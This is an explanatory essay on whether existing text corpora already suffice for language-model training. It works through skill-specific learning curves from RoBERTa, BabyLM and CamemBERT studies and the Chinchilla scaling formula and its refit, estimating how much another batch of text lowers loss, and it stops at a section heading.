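# Whether existing text data sets already suffice for language tasks

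## The claim that existing text is enough, and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train them on very large collections of writing, which by 2023 had been growing by more than half each year, according to *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit. People write new text far more slowly than that, and the research institute Epoch AI has forecast that developers will eventually use up the public stock of text.

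Forecasters of AI progress disagree about how much a shortage of text would matter. One view is that the good existing collections already describe language well enough for a model to learn it, so more text would add little capability and a shortage would matter little. Judging this view requires a few technical terms and a precise statement of the claim.

### How a model learns from text

A model's corpus is the text a developer trains it on. Software first cuts the corpus into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so 300 billion tokens are roughly 230 billion words.

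Training begins with pretraining, its longest stage. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token the writer actually used. The predictions are random at first, but according to the UK government paper, they end up significantly better than a person's guesses about the next word of a randomly chosen document. Developers could use the web on such a scale because the text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it.

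The average size of the error is the loss. For a single token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, in a unit called the nat. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half incurs a loss of 0.69 nats. At one in fifty the loss is 3.91, and complete certainty would bring it to zero. Over a text of N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token N)]

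No model gets to zero on ordinary writing, since a sentence can usually go on in several sensible ways.

Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity is in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the perplexity of Pythia-160m, a small model with 160 million parameters, fell on unseen text from about 63,000 at the first step to about 50 after some 300 billion tokens, which is a drop in loss from 11.1 nats to 3.9. Over the same run, its score on BLiMP, a test of grammar, rose from 48 percent to 74 percent. Each BLiMP item pairs a grammatical sentence with a faulty one, and the model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one, so 48 percent is about chance. Pythia-410m, a larger model trained on the same text, reached 80.5 percent.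 A score can evidently stop rising because the model is too small, even when there is plenty left to learn from the corpus.

Developers care about loss because it correlates with other abilities. In the UK government paper's example, a model that predicts code and mathematical writing extremely well is more likely to solve programming puzzles and mathematics problems. This is to be expected, because the next token in a worked physics solution depends on physics as well as grammar. A corpus teaches both a language and much of what people have written in it, and people arguing about whether existing text is "enough" tend to switch between the two.

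### What makes text high-quality

A raw crawl of the web, such as the public archive Common Crawl, contains navigation menus, advertising, spam and many thousands of copies of the same legal notice. One way to define quality is by origin. Books, encyclopaedias, scientific papers and journalism count as high-quality because an editor or reviewer has usually checked them. Developers also extract useful text from the crawl itself. They discard near-copies, use a program to score the remaining pages, for instance by their resemblance to reference works or teaching material, and keep those with the best scores. Researchers can check whether the filtering worked by training one model on the selected text and another on an equal amount of different text, then comparing them on the same tests.

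The amount of text that counts as high-quality is therefore not fixed. Epoch AI raised its estimate of the available high-quality text substantially, based on findings that carefully filtered web pages work well and that models can benefit from several passes over the same text. A larger raw crawl can also yield better text, because the developer can discard more of it. Anyone who argues that "the existing good text" suffices is therefore referring to a stock whose size depends on how much work people have put into extracting it.

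### Three claims in one

The strongest form of the argument is roughly that a language has a limited grammar and a vocabulary that changes slowly. A corpus of several trillion tokens contains the common constructions millions of times and most of the rare ones often enough to learn, across nearly every subject people write about. Another trillion tokens from similar sources would mostly repeat the same constructions and facts. Returns to additional text are known to fall, and developers can get more out of less text by selecting it carefully. On this view, developers who ran out of new writing would lose very little.

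The argument that existing text is enough combines three claims that need different evidence. The saturation claim is that language skills, such as grammar and fluent phrasing, stop improving early in training. Researchers test it by scoring a model on those skills at successive points in its training. The small-returns claim is that text beyond the present corpora improves models too little to matter. Testing it requires a measured rate of improvement and some idea of what the improvement is worth. The no-bottleneck claim is that a shortage of new text does not hold AI back. It concerns AI development as a whole, including whatever developers can use in place of new text.

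The saturation claim is quite plausible. *Reading Without a Reader* estimates that a child has heard about 100 million words by the age of 13. The Pythia models processed about 230 billion, around 2,300 times as many. This rough comparison suggests that a shortage of example sentences is an unlikely obstacle to learning grammar. It does not show that a text-only learner could manage on as few words as a child, because children also see, touch and talk back.

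The inference from saturation to no bottleneck is questionable. Linguists distinguish formal competence, getting the form of a language right, from functional competence, using the language to do things. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) lists four parts of functional competence: formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a described situation, and social reasoning. Models acquire formal competence relatively easily but have much more difficulty with functional competence.

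*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the gap for OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published saved copies from many stages of its training. OLMo 2 passed 80 percent on BLiMP within 25 billion tokens. It needed at least 300 billion, twelve times as many, to stay above chance on false-belief tasks. In these tasks, the model must work out what a character believes when she doesn't know something the reader knows, such as that an object was moved while she was out of the room. If the world's text had run out at 25 billion tokens, the saturation claim would have looked well supported even though the model still lacked a basic piece of social reasoning.

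OLMo 2's false-belief results were erratic, and on the items where the character really is mistaken they worsened during training, so they do not show that more text reliably improves this skill. But the same separation appears in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), where a model began to write well-formed prose somewhere between 5 and 13 billion tokens into training, with no matching jump in its scores on school mathematics, general knowledge and common sense.

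*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* attributes most of the improvement in models' mathematics to gathering high-quality data sets. It reports that the developers of Qwen2.5-Math, a Chinese model, accumulated up to a trillion tokens of mathematical text, some of it machine-generated. The model did not need this text to learn English or Chinese. The essay also reports that published scientific papers record the end product but leave out much of the process, including the design of experiments, the investigation of failures, and the discussion of odd measurements. A model could be fluent and still lack data on that process.

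The no-bottleneck claim can also be true when the other two are false, because new text might be valuable yet replaceable. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, which is about competition policy, calls worries about data scarcity "overblown" because synthetic data and engineering workarounds reduce the need for data. It adds that the right kind of data matters more than volume. That last premise can just as well support the opposite conclusion, since developers can have trillions of tokens and still run short of the right kind of text.

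Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* takes a middle position. It argues that limits on data would slow a runaway improvement of AI by AI but not prevent it, because software progress means getting the same capability from less computing power and less data. On the other side, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI told Fortune (2024) that "there is a serious bottleneck here". He reasoned that developers who hit a limit on data can no longer scale up their models efficiently, and that scaling up had probably been the most important source of new capability. None of these arguments depends on whether models have learned grammar.

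### The textbook argument and Gwern's reply

The economist Scott Sumner gave an everyday example of the small-returns claim on the economics site Econlib in November 2024. A person who fully absorbs 10 well-chosen economics books, from introductory to advanced, knows quite a bit of economics. If that person then read 100 more good textbooks, Sumner wrote, they would surely not know ten times as much, and he doubted that they would know even twice as much. He suspected that language models were in the same position, and saw a sign of it in a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's next model, Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes. He thought progress might be slower than some enthusiasts expected, but that methods other than adding data might get round the problem.

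Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who has followed AI scaling for years, wrote in the comments that everyone in the field already knew about diminishing returns: "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." Researchers had measured the rate, and developers used the resulting formulas to design their models. Gwern argued that what matters is how fast the returns diminish and how that rate interacts with other inputs, since more computing power may extract more from each piece of text. Gwern added that the disappointing reports did not show that text had stopped helping. A training run might have failed, the new models might have used too little extra computing power for a noticeable improvement, or they might have predicted text as well as expected without doing better on practical tests. Sumner replied that his scepticism may have been correct, "but perhaps for the wrong reason",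 though he recalled people telling him that more data alone would bring big gains.

Gwern suspected a misunderstanding about the word "more". People who work on scaling mean something like 1,000 percent more text, not 10 or 50 percent. Sumner's step from 10 books to 110 is an increase of that size. If each elevenfold increase in reading doubled a reader's knowledge, which is Sumner's upper limit for that step, then three such increases, from 10 books to 13,310, would leave the reader knowing eight times as much economics. Whether that gain is worthwhile depends on how much effort the reading takes and how valuable the knowledge is.

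The same arithmetic also counts against the no-bottleneck claim. If each equal gain takes eleven times as much text as the one before, a finite stock allows only a few more gains, and developers who rely on text alone will soon run out. Steeply diminishing returns are a reason to look for other sources of progress, but a shortage of text would still hold back developers who have no other source.

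The choice of books also weakens the example. A hundred more economics textbooks would cover largely the same syllabus, so the example assumes the repetition it is supposed to demonstrate. One textbook from each of a hundred other fields would be the same amount of reading and would teach far more. Researchers can measure whether the next trillion tokens of web text are more like the hundred economics textbooks or the hundred from different fields.

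### What would count as evidence

Seven kinds of measurement bear on the three claims, and some affect the claims differently. For example, success in reusing or imitating text supports the no-bottleneck claim but neither supports nor weakens the small-returns claim, because a good substitute for new text may be valuable for the same reason new text is. Calling returns "too small to matter" also requires a standard. Even a fall in loss of a few hundredths of a nat may determine whether a model can do a task, so loss measurements are informative only alongside scores on the tasks that people care about.

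| Measurement | Claim it tests | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on separate skills at successive points in training | Saturation | Language skills flatten far below present corpus sizes, in large models too | They keep climbing, or flatten only in small models |
| Fall in loss from another batch of text | Small returns | Ten times more text barely changes loss or task scores | Small falls in loss still bring clear gains on tasks |
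| Share of a new batch that repeats the old | Small returns | Mostly copies, near-copies and familiar facts | Many new facts, subjects or kinds of writing |
| A small selection against the whole web | Small returns | The selection does as well, even for large models with long training | Its advantage fades as training goes on |
| Repeated passes over one corpus | No bottleneck | Many passes help nearly as much as new text | Gains fade after a few passes |
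| Rewritten or machine-generated text | No bottleneck | It replaces new human text across many skills | It helps only alongside fresh human text |
| Origins of recent gains in capability | No bottleneck | Mostly better methods and training on checkable tasks | Mostly larger or newly gathered corpora |

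## Which language skills stop improving with more text

The saturation claim is about particular skills, so each skill needs its own learning curve, a graph of a model's score against the amount of text it was trained on. A researcher trains the same design of model from scratch on corpora of, for example, 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, then gives each model the same test. If the score rises and then levels off, more text of that kind has stopped helping that skill, at least for that design.

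Scores from successive points in a single training run, like those for OLMo 2, take less compute to collect, but they are harder to interpret because a later copy of the model has had more training as well as more text. When models are trained on separate corpora, each one can train until it stops improving on its text.

Judging by eye where a curve levels off is unreliable, so researchers fit a formula to the points. One such formula is:

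score after n words = c − (c − s) × e^(−a × n^b)

Here s is the score without any training, c is the ceiling that the curve approaches, and a and b set where the curve rises and how steeply. After n words, the model has achieved a fraction 1 − e^(−a × n^b) of the possible gain. Setting this fraction to 0.9 gives n = (2.30/a)^(1/b), the number of words needed for 90 percent of the gain. The ceiling is an estimate, and if scores are still rising at the largest corpus, the data barely constrain c, so the 90 percent point could lie almost anywhere beyond that corpus's size.

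### Five kinds of test, from 1 million to 30 billion words

In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2021), Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues fitted this formula to scores for RoBERTa, a 2019 model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. They took 12 small versions of it from an earlier project, trained on Wikipedia and self-published books, with three versions for each of four corpus sizes from 1 million to 1 billion words. They added the original RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words, and three untrained copies with random parameters as a baseline.

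Two of the tests look inside the model. In classifier probing, the researchers freeze the model and train a small separate program to read labels, such as which word is a noun or who did what to whom, from the model's internal numbers. If the program does much better on a trained model than on an untrained one, training must have put the information there. Minimum description length probing also measures how much effort the program needs to extract the labels.

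The other three tests score what the model does. BLiMP is the grammar test with paired sentences. LAMA has more than 50,000 fill-in-the-blank statements, most of them factual. SuperGLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. The researchers used five of them, including answering yes-or-no questions, picking the likelier cause of an event, and deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Before testing each model on these tasks, they fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on labelled examples.

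Different language skills improve at very different amounts of training text. In classifier probing, the models made 90 percent of the attainable gain within 20 million words. For syntax, they reached that point at about 10 million words, while scores on semantic labels were still improving slightly after 100 million. The description-length curve looked much the same. The exception was a probing task built on Winograd sentences, in which only common sense can settle what a pronoun refers to. Scores on it rose significantly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words, although Zhang and colleagues warn that this data set is small and its results are noisy.

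Recall of facts grew fastest after 100 million words, and many of the LAMA curves had not clearly levelled off at 30 billion. Performance on most of the five SuperGLUE tasks improved fastest beyond 1 billion words, and only one task showed any sign of levelling off by 30 billion. Zhang and colleagues expected substantial further gains from 10 to 100 times more text.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that 10 to 100 million words are enough for most of the grammatical and semantic features they tested, and that something else drives the gains in understanding that come with more text. They could not fully identify it, but one candidate is knowledge of the world. In the 2020 preprint of their study, they reasoned that people acquire common sense mainly outside language, so a model trained only on text should need far more text than a person hears.

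Another possible explanation is that a model can hold grammatical information long before it uses it. Warstadt and others had earlier found that RoBERTa needs billions of words of training text before it tends to generalise from grammatical features rather than superficial ones. If this is the explanation, a model's ability to use grammar levels off much later than probing suggests.

### Some parts of grammar keep improving

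A single grammar score also hides large differences. The table shows the percentage of BLiMP pairs the models got right, averaged from Zhang and colleagues' published scores for the three models at each size.

| Words of training text | All of BLiMP | Determiner–noun agreement | Island effects | Quantifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 58.6 | 60.6 | 49.3 | 65.8 |
| 10 million | 72.0 | 90.7 | 50.6 | 61.3 |
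| 100 million | 78.4 | 94.4 | 62.0 | 62.4 |
| 1 billion | 81.8 | 95.7 | 66.5 | 67.0 |
| 30 billion (one model) | 85.4 | 97.0 | 80.7 | 69.8 |
| People | 88.6 | 92.2 | 84.9 | 86.6 |

Determiner–noun agreement is the rule that makes "these books" correct and "these book" wrong. It occurs constantly, and the models had nearly mastered it after 10 million words. Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of, so "What did Ann laugh because Bob dropped?" is ungrammatical. They are much less common, and about 60 percent of the improvement on them came after 100 million words. The quantifier items test contrasts such as "nobody ate more than two cookies" against the odd "nobody ate at least two cookies". The learning curve for these items is nearly flat because the models never learned the skill.

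Even the overall score can be read either way. It rose by only 7 points between the models trained on 100 million words and the original RoBERTa, trained on 30 billion, but that narrowed the gap with people from 10 points to 3, or by about two-thirds. Some of the gain may come from more varied text, because the original RoBERTa also learned from news and web pages.

### Two experiments in which more text added little

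Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021), in *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, gave the same 12 small models a different grammar test, SyntaxGym, which covers six groups of constructions. The models trained on a billion words scored highest in only three groups. On subordinate clauses, the models trained on 10 million and 100 million words clearly beat them. One of the 100-million-word models had a higher average than every billion-word model, while another scored 15 points lower. Because scores varied this much, three models for each amount of text are too few to show precisely where improvement levels off.

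Other measurements in the same study kept rising. A probe that reconstructs the grammatical tree of a sentence recovered on average 56, 61, 69 and 74 percent of the links between words for models trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. After fine-tuning, accuracy at parsing (producing such trees) rose by 14.5, 4.0 and 1.8 points with successive tenfold increases in text. The score for recognising paraphrases, which depends more on meaning, rose by 5.3, 2.8 and 2.0 points. The first gain in both series overstates the effect of the extra text, because the 1-million-word models also had fewer parameters. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues judged the last gains small for a computing cost of about $20,000, though a company selling a model to millions of people might well find them worth the money.

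Results for French support the saturation claim more strongly. In *CamemBERT*, Martin, Muller and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 110 million parameters on 138 gigabytes of web text, about 33 billion tokens, and another of the same design on a random 4-gigabyte sample of that text. After fine-tuning, the two models scored within a tenth of a point at tagging parts of speech and at parsing. The model trained on the small sample scored 0.3 points higher at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The full corpus improved only the recognition of names, by 0.9 points. Variety mattered more than size. A model trained on 4 gigabytes of Wikipedia scored 78.3 percent on the sentence-inference task, compared with 81.9 percent for the model trained on 4 gigabytes of mixed web pages.

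However, the experiment is a poor measure of what the other 134 gigabytes could add, because the model trained on the 4-gigabyte sample had not finished learning from it. Both models took the same number of training steps, so training passed over the sample more than 400 times and over the full corpus at most 13 times. Even after 400 passes, the model trained on the sample was still getting better at predicting unseen text.

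Scores on the inference test could also still improve. The smaller model scored 82.5 percent, while a version with 335 million parameters, trained on a similar web corpus, scored 85.7 percent. Martin and colleagues wrote that larger models and more complex tasks needed further research.

### Models limited to what a child hears

In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, researchers train models on at most 100 million words (roughly what a 13-year-old has been exposed to), or 10 million in a smaller category. The standard corpus mixes speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopaedia articles. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the 2023 winners outperformed Llama 2, a Meta model trained on about 2 trillion tokens, on the competition's tests. Wilcox (2025) concludes from the same round that models can learn robust linguistic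 generalisations from about as much text as a human encounters.

The most recent full results, in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), show that some entries roughly matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP. On GLUE, a set of understanding tasks, the entries trailed both that model and people. On EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge, their scores improved during training but stayed below 60 percent; guessing would score 50. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats EWoK as noisier than BLiMP, so small differences between entries mean little. But noise alone would not keep all the entries so close to guessing.

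In the organisers' own baselines, GPT-2 Small, an older and simpler design, did better on the language tasks when trained on more text but did not become more human-like. Its average on the tasks rose from 49.1 after training on 10 million words to 55.4 after training on 100 million, while its human-likeness score fell slightly, from 19.8 to 17.1. The human-likeness score is based partly on how well the model's predictions match people's reading times and the ages at which children learn particular words.

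Scores also depend on how a model is trained. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that scores correlated strongly with computing power, even though the rules fixed the amount of text. The organisers then also capped the total number of words a model could read in training, counting repeats. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains that a model that goes through a thousand-word article ten times uses ten thousand words of its allowance. Under that cap, the correlation largely disappeared in the two text-only categories.

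The 2026 round added Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best grammar scores on the leaderboard as of 6 May 2026 were 80.75 percent in English, from about 100 million words, and 81.70 percent in Dutch and 78.60 percent in Chinese, from 50 million words each. It also reports 85.97 percent for its own model of Quebec French. Each language has its own test, so these scores do not rank the languages, but they show that a small corpus can produce a high grammar score in languages other than English.

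Askari and colleagues, whose work Charpentier and colleagues summarise, tested whether models notice violations of Gricean maxims, the tacit rules of conversation such as being truthful and relevant. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million, but all of them did worse than children. The gap was largest for the maxim of quantity, which requires a speaker to give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

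The kind of text also affects which skills develop. Speech to children, for example, contains plenty of grammar but very little information about the world. *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) compares small French and English models and reports that training on Wikipedia favours tasks about meaning, while training on speech to children improves grammatical judgments in single-language models. A survey, *Language Model Behavior* (2023), describes a model with 8 million parameters, trained on 30 million words of speech to children, that performed about as well on syntax as standard models trained on a thousand times more text.

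### Whether the plateau extends to whole tasks

The claim that existing text is enough for "language tasks" may refer to translation, summarising, question answering or long argument. The experiments above measured some of the skills that these tasks require, and those skills level off at very different points. None of the experiments produced a learning curve for translation, summarising or long argument as a whole.

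To translate "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too big" into French, a translator must write *il* if "it" means the trophy and *elle* if it means the suitcase. English grammar permits both readings, and only knowing how objects fit into containers shows which is right. This is the Winograd problem, on which RoBERTa improved significantly only after training on a billion words. A translation model could therefore know both grammars perfectly and still pick the wrong pronoun. Summarising depends on judging how much a reader needs to hear, which is close to the maxim of quantity.

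The evidence on question answering conflicts. Performance on SuperGLUE's yes-or-no questions showed no clear plateau at 30 billion words. But Zhang and colleagues cite a French study by Micheli and others, in which models trained on 100 megabytes of text answered questions about as well as models trained on up to 4 gigabytes. They also cite Raffel and colleagues, who found that T5, a Google model, did about as well on SuperGLUE and other tasks with 500 million tokens of text as with 34 billion.

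T5 had about twice as many parameters as the largest model that Zhang and colleagues tested, and it processed 34 billion tokens in every case, repeating the smaller corpora many times. The RoBERTa models stopped training once their predictions on unseen text no longer improved. Longer training may therefore replace some of the extra text that understanding tasks appear to need. This supports the view that existing text is enough, though it is more about reusing text than about skills that stop improving with more of it.

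The experiments provide almost no evidence about long arguments. CamemBERT processes at most 512 tokens at a time, or fewer than 400 words, so its scores cannot show whether a model can sustain an argument over twenty pages. Zhang and colleagues mention a related study by Liu and others, who tested RoBERTa at successive points in its training. The model acquired linguistic abilities fastest and knowledge of the world more slowly, while its reasoning abilities never became stable.

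Chatbots also have to do these jobs on request, without fine-tuning for each one. The BabyLM organisers considered testing their models that way but decided the corpora were too small. Charpentier and colleagues cite Olsson and others, who found that models develop the internal mechanism for picking up a pattern from examples in a prompt only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A model can reach a good grammar score on a small fraction of that.

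All these thresholds are low by present standards. Thirty billion words is about 40 billion tokens, or one percent of a 4-trillion-token corpus, so a skill that was still improving at that size may have levelled off at larger ones. The RoBERTa curves are good evidence that understanding can keep improving after grammar has plateaued, but they cannot show whether it still improves with more text at the size of today's corpora.

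### How a flat curve can mislead

Sometimes scores stop rising because the test is too easy to measure further improvement. The French models tagged 97.7 percent of words correctly after training on 4 gigabytes of text and 97.8 percent after training on 138, so no corpus could have raised the score much more. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025), a later study of French models, found that better text sped up learning but hardly raised the final scores, and suggested that the benchmarks might be saturated.

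Counting errors instead of correct answers makes differences between high scores easier to see. In the study by Pérez-Mayos and colleagues, going from 100 million to 1 billion words raised tagging accuracy by only half a point, but that was 11 percent fewer mistakes. Harder test items also make differences easier to see. When the same researchers inserted extra clauses into the test sentences, every model did worse, but the billion-word models' scores fell the least.

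A small model can also stop improving because it has no capacity left, as the results from the two Pythia models suggest. The large RoBERTa models in these experiments have 125 million parameters, and today's leading models are far larger. A plateau at that size is therefore weak evidence about what a large model would gain from the same text. Measuring the learning curve at several model sizes would show whether the plateau moves.

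Some language skills show no improvement at first but improve with more text. One BabyLM test measures how closely a model's preferred past tenses for invented verbs such as "veed" match people's. According to Charpentier and colleagues, scores did not change over the first 10 to 50 million words and then began to climb. A researcher who stopped at 10 million words would have concluded that more text does not improve this skill.

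Whether existing text suffices can depend on what counts as a language task. A few hundred million words are nearly enough for tagging, parsing and everyday grammar, but a definition that covers everything people do in words also includes solving physics problems. Separating command of a language from the knowledge expressed in it is useful, but many tasks involve both. Performance on the SuperGLUE task of deciding whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences showed no clear plateau at 30 billion words, even though the task seems to test only command of the language.

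A defender of the saturation claim could call every skill that keeps improving "knowledge" rather than language skill, and then no result would count against the claim. Naming the task first prevents this. A forecaster who cares about translating contracts needs a learning curve for that task, because a grammar score is not a substitute.

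## Calculating how much another batch of text lowers the loss

The learning curves for separate skills stop at about 40 billion tokens, and developers now train on hundreds of times more. Loss is easier to track on larger data sets, because every training run measures it and no model reaches the best possible score early on. Researchers fit a formula to the losses of many small runs, then use it to estimate the loss of a run that nobody has done yet. This lets them quantify the claim that more text brings small returns, but the estimate is in nats, so a forecaster still has to find out how much a drop of a few thousandths of a nat improves performance on language tasks.

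### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. This team at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and described their final losses as:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The other five letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the runs.

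E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would incur. A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, since even a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of the ideal. B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The exponents set how quickly the penalties shrink as N and D grow. If β were 1, doubling the text would halve the data penalty. At the published value of 0.28, doubling the text removes only 18 percent of that penalty, and halving the penalty takes about 12 times as much text.

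The formula assumes that the model reads each token about once, so repeated text needs a different one, and better filtering changes the constants.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula by finding the constants that brought the predicted losses closest to the measured ones, using an error measure that limits the influence of outliers. No equation gives these constants directly, so their program started from a grid of guesses, improved each one in small steps and kept the best result.

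The formula is mainly used to divide a computing budget between model size and text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, which meant that the large models of 2022 had been trained on too little text for their size. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used the same computing budget for 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, over 7 points higher than Gopher.

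### Why Epoch AI refitted the formula

The published constants implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was best, but Chinchilla itself had used 20, and two other methods in the same study also gave about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Without the original data, they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each point. Their fit gave quite different constants and a ratio of about 20.

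Two mistakes explain the difference. The team averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller numbers triggered the original program's stopping rule before it reached the best fit. One of the lead researchers confirmed this. The study also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The early stop also made the error margins implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such narrow margins would have required about 600,000 training runs.

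The advice to developers held up better than the estimated value of more text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant as budgets grow, provided α and β are about equal.

### From 15 trillion tokens to 30 trillion

Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. With the rounded published constants, the text penalty at that size is 410.7 / (1.5 × 10^13)^0.28 = 410.7 / 4,890 = 0.0840 nats. At 30 trillion tokens it is 410.7 / 5,937 = 0.0692 nats, so doubling the text lowers the loss by 0.015 nats. With the refitted constants, the penalty falls from 0.0316 to 0.0245 nats, a reduction of 0.007 nats.

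| | Published constants, rounded | Published constants, unrounded | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Text penalty at 15 trillion tokens | 0.084 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Gain from 15 to 30 trillion tokens | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Gain from 15 to 300 trillion tokens | 0.048 | 0.042 | 0.021 |
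| Gain from 400 to 800 billion parameters | 0.0097 | 0.0099 | 0.0095 |

With any of these constants, doubling the text lowers the total loss by less than one percent. An earlier doubling, from 50 billion to 100 billion tokens, lowers the loss five to eight times as much, by 0.073 nats with the rounded constants and 0.057 nats with the refit. This is the diminishing return that Gwern described to Sumner.

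In the formula, each doubling of the text removes the same share of the remaining text penalty, 18 percent with the rounded constants and 22 percent with the refit, and the gains do not stop at any size. But each doubling requires as much new text as has been used so far. The curve does not show when a developer will run out of text, because that depends on the supply.

Doubling a model's parameters takes as much extra computation as doubling its training text, so the gains can be compared directly. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, doubling the text lowers the loss more under the rounded published constants (0.015 against 0.0097 nats), while doubling the parameters lowers it more under the refit (0.0095 against 0.007). Such a model has about 38 training tokens per parameter, which is below the best ratio under the published constants (70) and above the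 best ratio under the refit (20). For a model with 8 billion parameters, doubling the size lowers the loss by 0.037 nats under either set of constants, several times the gain from doubling the text.

How far a larger model could make up for missing text also depends on the constants. With the refit, a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to grow to about 2.5 trillion parameters to match the gain from training on 300 trillion tokens. With the rounded published constants, no increase in size would be enough, because removing the model's entire size penalty would lower the loss by 0.046 nats, while the extra text would lower it by 0.048.

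### Two fits that agree on the data and disagree beyond it

The refit corrects a known mistake and agrees with the other methods, so 0.007 nats is the better estimate. But the two fits' estimates differ by a factor of two, which shows that we can learn little from the runs about text on this scale.

The two sets of constants give nearly the same predictions within the range of the data, from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the unrounded published constants predict a loss of 2.16 nats and the refit predicts 2.17. The refit has a higher floor (E) and a text penalty that is smaller and shrinks faster, and these differences nearly cancel over that range. They no longer cancel at 15 trillion tokens, which is 30 times the top of the range. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the published constants then predict 1.81 and the refit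 predicts 1.89. The refit's constants are also uncertain. B has a standard error of 1,293, more than half its value, and Besiroglu and colleagues could recover each loss from the chart only to within about 0.01 nats, which is more than the gain in question.

Better fitting does not remove the ambiguity, because a forecaster must still choose among many curves that fit the same training runs equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, ran the standard procedure on four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, then searched for other constants that fitted each set at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest computing budget in each set. The computation needed to reach a given loss differed between equally good fits by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

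Another test is to fit the formula only to the runs that used less computation and check how well it predicts the rest. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) reports this test on the Chinchilla data. The formula described all the runs well when it was fitted to all of them. When it was fitted only to the runs that used less computation, it predicted poorly across a 50-fold gap in computation, and it did worse as the gap widened. Going from the formula's 500 billion tokens to 300 trillion is a 600-fold gap in text alone.

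The formula also has the wrong shape in one respect that matters here. It adds the two penalties separately, so doubling the text gains the same 0.007 nats for a small model as for a huge one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on two large grids of runs and found an interaction: increasing size and text together lowers the loss more than the separate effects would suggest. Their formula raises the sum of the two penalties to a power k:

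L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k equal to 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. When Videau and colleagues predicted the loss of runs with more text than any in the fit, the Chinchilla formula was off by 2.0 percent on one grid and 1.4 percent on the other, while their formula was off by 0.9 and 0.6 percent. On a loss of 2 nats, even a 1.4 percent error is nearly 0.03 nats, although some of that error cancels when one prediction is subtracted from another.

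If the interaction between model size and the amount of text persists at today's sizes, bigger models gain more from the same additional text, as Gwern suggested. Developers would then lose more from a shortage of text as their models grow.

The next 15 trillion tokens would therefore probably lower the loss by something closer to 0.01 nats than to 0.1, but nobody has enough data to say firmly whether the figure is 0.007 or 0.015.

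### Why E is not the entropy of language

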